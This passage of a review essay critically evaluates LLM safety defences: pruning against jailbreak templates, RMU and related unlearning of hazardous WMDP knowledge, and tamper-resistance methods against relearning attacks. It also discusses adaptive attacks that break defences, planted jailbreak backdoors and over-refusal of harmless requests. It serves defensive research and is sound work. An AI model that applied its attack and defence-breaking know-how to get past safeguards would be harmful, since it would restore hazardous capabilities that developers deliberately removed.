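Attackers can also adapt to a defence. Robey and colleagues optimised attack strings against a stand-in for their defence and found them no stronger than ordinary ones. But when Lin and colleagues let the older reworded attack adapt to SmoothLLM, it succeeded on Qwen2.5 28% of the time, compared with 32% without a defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences with attacks designed for each one, and criticised the common practice of testing on fixed collections of old attack prompts. Strings tuned to an undefended model are especially easy to stop with a defence that changes characters.

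### Pruning for Protection

Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024), in *Pruning for Protection*, left the prompt alone and pruned the model with a method called WANDA. It scores each weight by multiplying the weight's size by the strength of the input it receives:

score = |weight| × input strength

WANDA is a pruning method designed to do as little damage as possible. It scores each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of its input, measured on sample text, and removes the lowest-scoring share of the weights feeding each output. A weight of 0.8 with an input strength of 1 scores 0.8, so WANDA would remove it before a smaller weight of 0.5 with an input strength of 2, which scores 1.0.

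The team wrote 225 harmful tasks, 45 in each of five categories: misinformation, cybercrime, hate speech, substance abuse and other dangerous practices, and unlawful behaviour. They inserted each task into ten jailbreak templates, which used role play, distraction or claims of special authority, to produce 2,250 prompts. They tested LLaMA-2 Chat, Vicuna 1.3 and Mistral Instruct v0.2, each with 7 billion parameters, after removing 10%, 20% or 30% of the weights in the attention layers without retraining the models.

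LLaMA-2 Chat improved most, with refusals up by 8.5% on average across the five categories. Its resistance peaked at 20% sparsity and fell below the unpruned model's at 30%. Vicuna improved moderately, and Mistral hardly changed. Hasan and colleagues link the size of the gain to each model's initial safety, because LLaMA-2 Chat had received the most safety training and refused most often before pruning. This is plausible, since pruning cannot strengthen refusal behaviour that barely exists, but three models from different developers are too few to establish the relationship.

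The improvement after pruning had to come from additional refusals rather than from damage to the harmful answers. The judge sorted replies into refused, incomplete and correct, and the team counted both incomplete and correct replies as successful jailbreaks. A pruned model that tried to help but wrote nonsense would therefore have looked just as unsafe as before.

It is less clear how general those refusals were. Each template accounts for a tenth of the prompts, so a model that started refusing just one more template could gain up to 10 percentage points. Two further tests add little support:

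- On a different set of harmful requests, LLaMA-2 Chat failed to refuse 21 of 5,720 prompts before pruning and 14 at 20% sparsity.
- Automatically generated attack strings worked on four of ten requests before pruning, on none at 30% sparsity, and on four again at 40%. Hasan and colleagues report p = 0.03 for the result at 30%, but a two-sided exact test gives about 0.09, before any correction for testing four sparsity levels.

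Pruning mostly preserved general ability. At 20% sparsity, LLaMA-2 Chat's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 48.3% to 47.5%, and its perplexity on ordinary text rose from 6.94 to 7.16. Its score on school maths, the benchmark that most depends on getting several steps right, fell from 19.7% to 18.2% at 20% sparsity and to 15.5% at 30%. The model lost about a fifth of its original maths score at 30%, so the claim that pruning causes no significant reduction is too strong for the heaviest pruning.

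### Sharper attention as the cause

Hasan and colleagues propose that pruning makes the model less easily distracted by the jailbreak template. They first measured the entropy of attention, which is higher when a token spreads its attention more evenly. Equal attention to four tokens has an entropy of 2 bits, while shares of 85%, 5%, 5% and 5% have an entropy of about 0.85 bits. Entropy fell in the pruned models, and the decline levelled off at 20% sparsity.

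They then measured where the attention went:

focus = attention from task tokens to task tokens / all attention from task tokens

"Task tokens" are those of the harmful request, not the template around it. Focus is the share of their attention that they direct to one another, so it is 0.3 if 30% goes to one another and 70% to the template. Focus peaked at 20% sparsity, as did resistance to jailbreaks. This is suggestive, but it rests on a handful of sparsity levels in one model. The team did not test whether sharpening attention by some other means increased refusals.

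Another measurement suggests a different cause. The pruned model predicted jailbreak templates less well than the original did, even when the templates contained harmful tasks that both models predicted equally well on their own. Hasan and colleagues interpret this as greater sensitivity to artificial language. Pruning could also have mildly damaged the model overall, which may affect unusual text more than ordinary text.

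The two accounts predict different responses to harmless requests in the same templates. A model that focuses on the task should answer these requests, because the task is harmless. A model that reacts to the strange template should refuse more of them too, as Kaya's 4-bit copy of Llama did. Hasan and colleagues report no such test, so their study doesn't show whether the model responds better to harm or just refuses more prompts that look like jailbreaks.

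They also report no comparison with random pruning at the same sparsity. Pruning 20% of the weights in the attention layers worked better than pruning 20% of those in the other large layers or in all layers. But the attention layers hold only about a third of LLaMA-2's weights, so the most successful version also removed the fewest weights. Its advantage could come from where the weights were removed or from the smaller amount of damage. Random pruning at the same sparsity would probably do more damage than WANDA, so the study would need one control matched for the number of weights removed and another matched for damage.

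### Pruning newer models

Later results don't support moderate pruning as a general defence. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) measures an ordinary Qwen2.5-7B under several pruning methods as a baseline. SparseGPT is another method designed to preserve the model's behaviour, while magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights.

| Pruning | Jailbreaks succeed | Harmless requests refused | School maths |
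|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 0.4% | 80.1% |
| WANDA, 20% | 9.3% | 0.8% | 79.6% |
| SparseGPT, 20% | 9.0% | 0.9% | 77.0% |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 17.3% | 1.1% | 68.5% |
| Magnitude, 50% | 5.7% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

WANDA pruning at 20%, the level that worked best on LLaMA-2 Chat, slightly increased jailbreak success on Qwen. The only pruning method in the table that lowered jailbreak success on Qwen also destroyed the model's ability to do school maths.

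*UniComp* reports that using WANDA to remove half of the weights raised resistance to jailbreaks from 87% to 91% in Llama-3.1-8B but lowered it from 87% to 35% in Qwen-2.5-7B. These numbers are doubtful because exactly 35.00 appears for three different compressed versions of Qwen and exactly 90.97 for three pruned versions of Llama, which looks like a copying error. The judge also agreed with people on only 8 of 13 sampled jailbreak replies. The scores for plain harmful requests look more reliable. Both models refused fewer of these after pruning, with the refusal rate falling from 87% to 78% in Llama and from 91% to 86% in Qwen.

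*Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026), a review, concludes that pruning makes models more vulnerable to jailbreaks because harmful and harmless prompts become harder to tell apart internally. This conclusion is also too broad, since pruning made LLaMA-2 Chat more resistant. The effect may depend on whether pruning removes weights that refusal depends on. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) cites several studies in which removing 1% to 5% of a model's neurons, chosen for their role in safety, badly weakened refusal while mostly sparing general ability. The paper's own defence prunes such neurons and then retrains the model so that refusal depends on more of the network.

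Heavy pruning can defeat an attack simply by damaging the model. According to *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026), a jailbreak planted in a model's weights remained almost as effective after 30% pruning and failed only at 50%, by which point the model had lost much of its general knowledge.

### Pruning aimed at harmful answers

More recent pruning defences choose weights for their role in harmful output, but this doesn't guarantee that pruning affects only harmful behaviour. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), removing 3% of the weights in a single pass brought modest safety gains but cut the usefulness score to 2.70, compared with 7.95 for a model given ordinary preference training instead. Pruning in repeated small steps worked much better, reducing the rate of unsafe replies in two larger Mistral models from 24.2% and 15.8% to about 4% each. These pruned models refused harmless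 requests at a moderate rate.

Orgad and colleagues removed far fewer weights, between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the total, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion parameters. For each weight W, they estimated how much setting it to zero would change the model's error L in reproducing a harmful answer:

score = W × ∂L/∂W

A negative score means the weight helps produce the harmful answer. They set the weights that helped most to zero, except those that also ranked as important for harmless tasks.

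They then scored how harmful and specific the replies were, from 0 to 1. Pruning lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 0.238 to 0.001 under an attack that combined translation with a jailbreak template. Under an attack that filled the prompt with 256 examples of compliance, the score fell less, from 0.425 to 0.239, and with 16 examples pruning made no clear difference. Pruning worked better on Qwen2.5-14B, whose score fell from 0.286 to 0.021 with 256 examples.

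This study includes controls that *Pruning for Protection* lacks. Removing random weights of matching magnitude did not reproduce the effect, nor did removing the next-highest-ranked weights. When the team used the same method to target factual knowledge, harmful ability and factual accuracy declined together, so there are some abilities the method can't isolate.

Extra refusals explain only part of the result. Pruned models refused more harmless questions about personal finance, but when the team also disabled refusal, the models often responded to harmful requests with repetitive or incoherent text. They could still explain why such requests were dangerous once the team supplied the opening words. These explanations are a much closer comparison than a multiple-choice test because they covered the same subjects in full sentences, although explaining a danger usually takes less detail than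 giving instructions. Harmless instructions of similar length and difficulty, with refusal disabled in the same way, would be an even closer comparison.

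## Unlearning hazardous knowledge with random targets

Orgad and colleagues pruned weights that they had chosen for their role in harmful answers. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), a widely used method for removing hazardous knowledge from language models, instead trains a model to replace its internal activity on hazardous text with a random vector. Most of the evidence suggests that the examples of hazardous text used in training determine which knowledge RMU removes. But because the vector is random, RMU's ability to erase knowledge about bioweapons and leave most other knowledge intact might instead mean that hazardous knowledge is simply fragile.

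### What WMDP measures

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the standard test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. *ICCU* (2026) counts 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. To avoid publishing dangerous details, experts wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to, borders on or forms part of hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues also withheld 122 especially sensitive biology questions. Models scored about the same on these as on the public ones, before and after unlearning, which suggests that the public questions are a reasonable proxy.

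Each question has four options, and the option with the highest score from the model counts as its answer. A model with no relevant knowledge should therefore get about 25% right. If a model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest,

accuracy = k + 0.25 × (1 − k)

An accuracy of 54.4% corresponds to answering 39% of the questions without guessing, and 26.5% corresponds to only 2%. The surviving fractions in this section therefore use accuracy minus 25 points. A score reliably below 25% would be suspicious, because a model can only avoid the right answers if it encodes which ones are right.

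The true floor may be somewhat higher than 25%. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) suspect that models can guess some answers from their wording. Among the 28 cybersecurity questions they analyzed, the right answer was the longest option about 12 times, compared with the 7 expected by chance.

Li and colleagues warn that a model with a high WMDP score is not necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. WMDP is also a weak test of how fragile long, complex answers are, because most of its questions need only one or a few facts. So if hazardous knowledge fails early on this test, rarity is a more likely reason than complexity.

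### How RMU works

RMU uses two collections of text. For biology, the hazardous collection consists of research papers related to the WMDP questions, and for cybersecurity it consists of passages from the code-sharing site GitHub. The ordinary collection is WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. Training then follows four steps:

1. Keep a frozen copy of the original model. Draw a random vector u of length 1, choose a strength c, and keep both fixed.
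2. Run hazardous text through the model and measure how far each token's activation at one chosen layer is from c × u.
3. Run ordinary text through both copies and measure how far apart their activations are at that layer.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce both distances, and repeat.

The two distances form the two terms of the loss:

loss = a × |h(hazardous) − cu|² + b × |h(ordinary) − h₀(ordinary)|²

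Here h is the activation in the model under training, h₀ is the activation in the frozen copy, and a and b set the balance between forgetting and retaining. Suppose activations had only two numbers and the target cu were (6, 8). A hazardous token with the activation (1, 2) would add 5² + 6² = 61 to the first term, so training would pull its activation towards (6, 8). If an ordinary token's activation moved from (3, 1) to (3, 2), it would add 1 to the second term, and training would pull it back.

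After successful training, later layers receive nearly the same vector for every token of hazardous text, which leaves them with little information about its content.

Variants of RMU change the target. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) describes Adaptive RMU, which sets the strength in proportion to the length of the original activation. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested RAd, which adds the vector to the original activation, so the target becomes h₀ + cu.

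### The choice of text supplies the targeting

The first term of the loss applies only to hazardous text and the second only to ordinary text, so the model can minimize both only by learning to distinguish the two kinds of text. In effect, training teaches the model to detect text from the hazardous collection and map it to the random vector, even though the vector itself contains no information about biology or weapons.

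If this is right, replacing the random vector with a meaningful one should make little difference to how much the model forgets. An early version of the WMDP paper used a method called CUT, whose vectors pointed from the model's activations for "You are an expert at [hazardous subject]" to its activations for "You are a novice at [hazardous subject]". In the chat model Zephyr-7B, CUT lowered average accuracy on the biology and cybersecurity questions from 54.2% to 27.1%, and MMLU from 58.5% to 57.0%. RAd, using a random vector in the same model, lowered WMDP accuracy from 54.4% to 26.5% and MMLU from 58.4% to 56.4%.

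The vector's direction can still have large side effects. When Dang and colleagues used a refusal direction in Llama-3-8B, the model refused every harmless instruction in their test. With a random vector, it refused 4.8%, close to the original model's 3.8%. WMDP accuracy was similar, at 31.8% and 34.0%, so WMDP and MMLU scores alone would not have revealed the difference in refusals.

But changing the text changes what the model forgets. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied RMU to Llama-3.1-8B with three kinds of target, one of them harmless.

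| Knowledge to remove | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | MMLU after (65.1% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 64.0% | 26.7% | 45.5% |
| Hazardous cybersecurity | 57.6% | 28.7% | 52.8% |
| Dates of 20th-century events | 68.4% | 33.0% | 56.8% |

RMU also removed most of the model's knowledge of the harmless dates. Afterwards, the model was slightly more accurate on the dates than on the hazardous subjects, but its MMLU score was also higher, and different settings could explain both differences. The table does not clearly show that hazardous knowledge is especially easy to erase.

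The targeting also disappears when the same vector is added to a model's activations for every prompt. Dang and colleagues tried this on untrained copies of their models, using vectors for concepts such as truthfulness. As they increased the strength, WMDP and MMLU scores either stayed the same or fell together.

A detector that learns from research papers and Wikipedia articles can be crude, because the two collections differ in subject, vocabulary and style as well as in hazard. CUT mostly preserved scores on college biology and college computer science, but scores on virology and computer security fell sharply. Li and colleagues had prepared harmless biology and computing texts for the second collection, but they used Wikipedia because the method worked better when the two collections were clearly different. Using Wikipedia makes training easier, but it does less to train the model to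 distinguish a dangerous virology paper from a harmless one.

### Fixed and redrawn vectors

Dang and colleagues also tested whether the random vector has to stay the same throughout training. They trained one copy of Zephyr-7B with a single fixed vector and another with a new random vector at every step. The cosine in the table compares each copy's activations on WMDP with the original model's, and a value of 1 means they point in the same direction.

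| Version | WMDP | MMLU | WMDP knowledge kept | MMLU knowledge kept | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.4% | 58.4% | | | |
| Fixed vector | 26.5% | 56.4% | 5% | 94% | 0.11 |
| Redrawn vector | 53.1% | 58.2% | 96% | 99% | 0.98 |

The fixed vector removed nearly all the measured hazardous knowledge and little of the general knowledge, which gives a targeting factor t of about 0.05. The redrawn vector hardly changed anything.

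It would be easy to conclude that noise can't remove hazardous knowledge and that only a consistent push can. But the redrawn vectors never turned into noise inside the finished model. In RAd, the target is the original activation plus a random vector. If the vectors point equally often in every direction, they average to zero, and the expected value of the forgetting term is

average of |h − (h₀ + cu)|² = |h − h₀|² + c²

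This is smallest when h = h₀, meaning that the activation has not changed. Redrawing the vector therefore turns the forgetting term into a second retaining term. The cosine of 0.98 shows that the activations barely moved, so the redrawn vector fails as a control for the size of the intended change.

Plain RMU should behave differently, because its target leaves out the original activation. If its vectors were redrawn and averaged to zero, the loss would be lowest when the activation shrank to zero, which also destroys its content. But the random vectors that Dang and colleagues' 2025 paper describes for RMU do not average to zero. Their entries are all positive before scaling, so two independent vectors have a cosine of about 0.75, and redrawing them should act much like using one fixed vector. The 2026 experiment did not test this, but CUT provides some support. It drew a different vector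 from its set for each batch of text and still worked, presumably because its novice-minus-expert vectors were fairly similar.

The fixed vector does show that a large enough arbitrary disturbance can make knowledge inaccessible. If the vector is at right angles to the original activation, a cosine of 0.11 means it is about nine times as long as the activation. The random vectors that Korznikov and colleagues added while a model was running were at most three quarters as long as the activation. A vector nine times as long would presumably ruin the processing of almost any text, so its success on hazardous text is poor evidence that hazardous knowledge is fragile.

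The effect of a fixed random vector also varies between models and experiments. In Qwen2.5-7B, it lowered WMDP accuracy only from 64.4% to 58.8%, perhaps because the push was small compared with that model's activations. In Zephyr-7B, MMLU after unlearning ranged from 52.7% to 56.4% across experiments in the same paper, so the two-point loss in the table is the smallest of several.

Researchers could test fragility directly by replacing the hazardous collection with harmless biology that the model knows equally well, while keeping the vector, its strength and the number of training steps the same. If the same training erased the hazardous knowledge but not the harmless knowledge, the hazardous knowledge would be more fragile.

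### Methods that lower both scores

Other unlearning methods can reach 25% on WMDP by wrecking the model. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) compares several of them. The simplest, gradient ascent, trains the model to predict hazardous text as badly as possible. Negative preference optimization (NPO) does the same but makes smaller updates as the hazardous text becomes less likely. The paper's own method, UUE, changes the model only along directions that the activations for ordinary text hardly use. The table shows the results for Zephyr-7B, with t calculated from the published scores.

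| Method | WMDP | MMLU | WMDP knowledge kept | MMLU knowledge kept | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 60.8% | | | |
| Gradient ascent | 24.5% | 24.3% | none | none | undefined |
| NPO | 41.2% | 44.0% | 55% | 53% | 1.0 |
| RMU | 35.6% | 42.4% | 36% | 49% | 0.7 |
| UUE | 35.4% | 48.7% | 35% | 66% | 0.5 |

Gradient ascent produced the lowest WMDP score, but the model also scored at chance on MMLU. For NPO, general damage could account for the entire drop in WMDP score. Wang and colleagues note that a low WMDP score alone is not enough to show selective forgetting.

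RMU looks far worse here than RAd did in the same model. The methods and their settings differ, and the tests may too, because Wang and colleagues say they focused on MMLU topics similar to biosecurity and cybersecurity. Part of the loss could therefore come from an overly broad target.

### Forgetting that spreads to similar examples

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, studied this spread in image classifiers, where they could make the ideal comparison, with a model retrained from scratch without the deleted images. They deleted half of the couch pictures from a 100-class dataset. After gradient ascent, overall test accuracy was 69.6%, close to the retrained model's 72.1%. But accuracy on new couch pictures was 31.0%, versus 49.6% after retraining, and accuracy on the couch pictures the model was supposed to keep was 66.6%, versus 99.7%.

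Their mathematical analysis explains why the damage is local. In a simple linear model, gradient ascent on one deleted example x_f adds an error to another example x_q that grows with

(x_q · x_f)²

If all the vectors have length 1, an example with a cosine of 0.9 to the deleted example gains nine times as much error as one with a cosine of 0.3.

Dolgova and Stich name random targets as one cause of damage to images similar to the deleted ones. Some methods give deleted images random labels, which conflict with what a retrained model would predict, and this conflict carries over to similar images. In their experiment, random labels reduced accuracy on the retained couch pictures to 88.2%. Accuracy was 97.4% when the labels came from a small model trained on similar retained images. On new couch pictures, however, random labels did about as well as retraining, and the replacement labels did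 slightly worse, though noise could explain the difference. Gradient ascent, which uses no random labels, hurt accuracy on couch pictures the most. Random targets are therefore at most part of the explanation, and these experiments did not include language models.

The analysis of random labels also helps explain why RAd's redrawn target vectors erase nothing. In theory, drawing new random labels at every step still erases what a classifier learned, because the labels average out to complete uncertainty. RAd's targets instead average out to the original activation.

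Su, Shah and Le (*PreUnlearn*, June 2026) measured the damage unlearning does to language models at three distances from the target. They built 100 small sets of Wikipedia passages on ten broad topics and made a model forget one set at a time. They then measured perplexity on the forgotten passages, other passages about the same topic, and passages about different topics, and gave the model a multiple-choice quiz. The results below are for gradient ascent in Llama-3.1-8B.

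| Passages | Perplexity after / before | Quiz accuracy before | Quiz accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 5.20 | 61.4% | 52.1% |
| Same topic | 3.80 | 57.9% | 54.3% |
| Different topics | 2.42 | 59.0% | 56.2% |

Su and colleagues summarise such spill-over with the ratio

log(perplexity rise elsewhere) / log(perplexity rise on the target)

A ratio of 0 means no spill-over, and 1 means equal damage everywhere. The average rises in the table give ratios of roughly 0.81 for the same topic and 0.54 for different topics, so by this measure unrelated passages were damaged more than half as much as the target. Spill-over appears smaller on the quiz, where accuracy on different topics fell by about a third as much as accuracy on the forgotten passages.

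Gradient ascent is close to a worst case because it has no term that protects other knowledge. Two milder methods raised perplexity on the forgotten passages by 5% to 65%, and their damage also faded with distance from those passages. All the target passages came from Wikipedia, so this pattern is a general feature of these methods, whether or not the target is hazardous.

### Harmless questions with a trigger word

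Unlearned models can also misbehave when a harmless question contains a single token from the hazardous text, according to the 2025 paper by Dang and colleagues. For example, a history question that mentions a virus could trigger the response the model learned for hazardous papers.

The paper compares this with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in a model. RMU pushes the activations of all tokens in the hazardous text towards the random target, including those of ordinary scientific terms. When such a term appears elsewhere, it can disturb the model's activations. In the paper's simplified analysis, the disturbance is small Gaussian noise, ε, with variance η in every direction. The change in the model's output then has a covariance of

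η JᵀJ

where J describes how strongly the output responds to changes in the activation. The damage therefore depends on both the size of the disturbance and the model's sensitivity to it.

The proposed repair adds small random noise to the model's activations on ordinary text during unlearning, so that the model learns to give stable answers despite it. Dang and colleagues report that this untargeted noise made the harmless output of unlearned models much more robust to trigger words, brought back little of the hazardous knowledge, and largely preserved general knowledge.

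The trigger-word problem is a failure of precision more than general damage, because the model may answer the same question correctly when the word is removed. Ordinary benchmarks can miss the problem if few of their questions contain such words.

### Stopping at equal damage

Sondej and Yang argue that most unlearning methods damage representations that many facts share. To illustrate this, they compared the weight changes needed to unlearn "The capital of France is Paris" with those needed to unlearn other facts. The overlap with the changes for "The capital of Spain is Madrid" was 84% as strong as the Paris fact's overlap with itself. For "Salt contains sodium", it was about 10%. These percentages measure how similar the weight changes are, not how much the model forgot.

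The method, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), tries to remove the shared part. A weight update is roughly the product of the activation entering a layer and the gradient, the training signal for how the layer's output should change. CIR subtracts the average and the most common directions from both before multiplying them. The final version removed 24 common directions from the activations and 36 from the gradients. The remaining update should be more specific to the hazardous fact.

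Sondej and Yang stopped training when the model's loss on WikiText reached a fixed percentage of its original value, so that they could compare how much hazardous knowledge each method removed within the same limit on damage. With a limit of 100.1%, two earlier methods lowered WMDP accuracy by at most one percentage point. Sondej and Yang then raised the limit for those methods to 103%. Their claim that CIR disrupted general performance 30 times less therefore mostly reflects the limits they chose.

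Xiao and colleagues later ran CIR in the same model with its WikiText loss at 100.1% of the original. Accuracy on hazardous biology fell from 64.0% to 22.1%, and on hazardous cybersecurity from 57.6% to 20.2%. MMLU stayed within 0.3 points of its original 65.1%. With the same rise in general loss, CIR removed nearly all the measured knowledge and the other methods almost none, so the amount of general damage can't explain the difference. Both hazardous-knowledge scores ended below the 25% expected from guessing. This may be chance, since the test sets were small, or the model may have learned to avoid answers it still recognises.

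Combining CIR with RMU gives a similar result. RMU alone lowered accuracy to 26.7% on hazardous biology questions and 45.5% on MMLU. With CIR added, accuracy was 27.9% on hazardous biology and 63.7% on MMLU. Nearly all of the MMLU loss from RMU was therefore unnecessary for forgetting.

Neither study tested a random weight change stopped at the same WikiText loss. The matching also relies on a crude measure of damage, as Singh and colleagues showed for perplexity with their rare-word tests. The average loss on Wikipedia articles could rise by only 0.1% even if the model's knowledge of a narrow field that those articles seldom cover were heavily damaged.

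### Why harmless biology is a better control

Average MMLU has the same weakness as WikiText loss. It covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. If unlearning destroyed three of them completely, lowering each from 60% to 25%, and all subjects counted equally, the average would fall by only

3 × 35 / 57 = 1.8 points

Dang and colleagues measured a loss of about two points with the fixed vector. This could mean slight damage everywhere or the complete loss of a few subjects near the target. The second possibility is a real concern, because CUT's average fell by only 1.5 points while its scores in virology and computer security fell sharply.

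MMLU questions may also be easier to preserve than WMDP questions because they cover better-known material. If hazardous facts disappear while school-level facts survive, rarity could explain the difference. Researchers could remove much of this advantage by using questions about harmless biology that are as specialised as the WMDP questions and that the model originally answers equally well, such as questions on plant viruses or the bacteria used in cheese-making. Ideally, they would also match the model's margins on the two sets of questions.

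Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) come closest to such a control in *RippleBench*. They took 584 topics from the WMDP biology questions, found related Wikipedia articles, and had a language model write 352,961 multiple-choice questions about them, sorted by distance from the hazardous topic. Before unlearning, Llama-3-8B did about equally well at every distance. People who tried a simpler subset also found near and distant questions equally difficult. Differences in difficulty are therefore unlikely to explain why an unlearned model does worse near the target.

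All eight unlearning methods tested, including RMU, reduced accuracy most near the target, and accuracy generally recovered with distance. Two of them, TAR and GradDiff, also caused steep losses far from the target, which looks like general damage. Earlier tests of the same methods on MMLU had shown only minimal losses. The pattern for RMU was almost the same in Llama and Zephyr, which suggests that it comes more from the method than from the model.

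Accuracy fell much less on questions about the closest topics than on the WMDP questions. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that the models had unlearned only the exact test items. This is doubtful for RMU, which trains on research papers and doesn't need the WMDP questions. The new questions may be less hazardous, in which case the gap would be a sign of precise targeting. They also come from Wikipedia, and RMU normally uses Wikipedia text to hold activations in place, so RMU may protect the kind of fact these questions test. Harmless questions from biology papers would avoid this bias.

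A drop in accuracy on nearby biology questions could come from general damage or from a target that is too broad, as with the close rewrites of nudity prompts. Researchers therefore also need equally difficult questions on a distant subject, such as medieval trade. If accuracy on both sets falls as much as it does on the hazardous questions, general damage is enough to explain the WMDP result.

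## Resistance to relearning and general loss of learning

Further training can undo unlearning. Anyone with a model's weights can train it on a few examples of the removed knowledge, and the rest often comes back. Researchers call this relearning, and they judge some defences by how slowly it happens.

A model may relearn slowly because the defence protects the removed knowledge selectively, or because the model now learns everything poorly. *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes the latter as loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's capacity to learn new information. It is the equivalent of general damage, applied to learning instead of output, and the targeting factor t carries over:

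t = share of relearning that survives the defence / share of new learning that survives it

Suppose that, after equal amounts of training, an undefended model regains 40 points on the removed knowledge and gains 20 points on a new task. If a defended model regains 8 points and gains 19, t is (8/40)/(19/20), or 0.21. If it regains 8 points but gains only 4, t is 1, and general loss of learning explains the whole effect. Both defences would get the same score on a test that measures only relearning.

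### A defence that blocks all training

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents an extreme example called SpecDef, which greatly magnifies part of a layer's effect and then adds a second layer that shrinks it back. For example, SpecDef might replace a single weight of 2 with 2,000 followed by 0.001, which leaves the output unchanged. If a training step then raises 0.001 to 0.0011, the product jumps from 2 to 2.2, whereas the same step would have moved the original weight only to 2.0001. Ordinary training steps therefore break the model, and much smaller ones teach it almost nothing.

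The team applied SpecDef to five randomly chosen layers of Llama-3.1-8B after another method had removed the model's knowledge of hazardous biology. The model's MMLU score changed by at most 0.6 points. When the multiplier was 10,000, training the model on hazardous biology made it collapse at every learning rate they tried.

SpecDef uses no information about biology or harm, so it also serves as an untargeted control. It stopped relearning completely. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that it prevents training on any data. They also prove that an attacker who knows the method can restore normal training by adding more layers.

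Training a defended model on a harmless task can show whether it has lost the ability to learn in general. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) proposed this check as a condition called trainability, which requires a defended model to learn harmless tasks in about as many steps as an undefended one. The paper made the condition optional because a defence that failed it would still stop attackers, but warned that people who only wanted to do harmless training would then have a reason to remove the defence.

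### What TAR checked

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced a defence called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They point out that overwriting a model with noise would also make it resistant to tampering, so a defence must preserve the model's abilities too.

TAR first trains the model to turn hazardous text into random vectors, much as RMU does. It then simulates attacks by training temporary copies on hazardous text for up to 64 steps, and adjusts the original weights to minimise

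loss = a × T(attacked weights) + b × R(released weights)

T is low if the attacked copy's prediction of each next word in hazardous text remains uncertain. R is low if the released model still handles ordinary text well. The constants a and b set the balance between T and R.

Tamirisa and colleagues found that, averaged over 26 attacks on Llama-3-8B, accuracy on the WMDP biology questions rose from 31.2% to 64.9% with RMU, but only from 28.1% to 35.2% with TAR. However, TAR substantially reduced MMLU accuracy on subjects unrelated to the target, from 67.3% to 54.7%.

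They also tested harmless learning by training the defended model on economics texts. Its accuracy on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while WMDP accuracy rose by only 2 points. This rules out a complete block on learning like SpecDef's. However, they didn't give an undefended model the same training, so it is unclear whether 5 points is a normal gain or much less than normal. They also used a tenth of the learning rate from one of their plotted attacks.

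Whenever TAR kept accuracy on hazardous subjects low after an attack, accuracy on other subjects was also low. Training on hazardous text seems to have broken the whole model, while training on economics did not. TAR may therefore make the model break only when it is trained on hazardous text, without limiting the damage to hazardous knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this acceptable because keeping the model useful is the attacker's responsibility, but they note that a user whose harmless data contained some hazardous text would also damage the model.

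Rosati and colleagues later found that ordinary training defeated TAR and every other earlier defence they tested once they varied the learning rate.

### The update-matched reference

*Not All Change Is Damage* (Li, Tao and colleagues, October 2026) identifies a gap in TAR's objective. The term R, which protects ordinary ability, applies only to the released weights, so a model that barely responds to any training could satisfy it perfectly.

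One repair is to check ordinary ability after a simulated attack as well. If this check compares the attacked model's predictions with those of the original model, which has not had the same training, the defence learns to reverse both harmful changes and the useful ones that training is meant to produce.

Li and colleagues instead give both models the same change. Their method, Update-Matched Unlearning (UMU), starts from a model that has already gone through ordinary unlearning and repeats four steps:

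1. Copy the defended model and train the copy for 20 steps on answers it should have forgotten.
2. Record how far every weight has moved after 5, 10 and 20 steps.
3. Add each recorded change to the defended model and to a frozen, undefended copy of the starting model.
4. Adjust the defence so that the changed defended model still fails on the forgotten questions but matches the changed undefended copy on other material.

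Training the undefended copy separately would not work, because it would follow a slightly different path and the difference would count against the defence. The quantity to minimise is

loss = average over k of [ F(D + Δₖ) + λ × KL(U + Δₖ, D + Δₖ) ]

D is the defended weights, U is the undefended weights, and Δₖ is the weight change recorded after k steps. F is high when forgotten answers return. KL measures how far apart the two models' predictions are on material they should retain, and is zero if the predictions match. The constant λ sets how much that match matters.

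Suppose the undefended copy gives some word a probability of 20% before the recorded change and 50% after it, and the changed defended model gives it 45%. The KL term pushes the defended model's score for the word in proportion to

defended probability − reference probability

With the old reference, the difference is 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25, so training pushes the word's score down and undoes most of what the model learned. With the matched reference, the difference is 0.45 − 0.50 = −0.05, so training pushes the score up slightly. The two differences are 0.30 apart, which is the change that learning produced.

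After 100 rounds, Li and colleagues take the last five saved versions, train each briefly on news classification, and release the one that learns best.

### Tests on invented authors and real people

Li and colleagues used two benchmarks. The first, *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), has 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors. Researchers first teach a model all of them, then make it forget some. Because the facts appear nowhere else, the researchers know exactly where the model learned them. Li and colleagues removed two authors, or 40 questions. The second benchmark, FaithUn, covers the removal of facts about real people that models learned in their original training.

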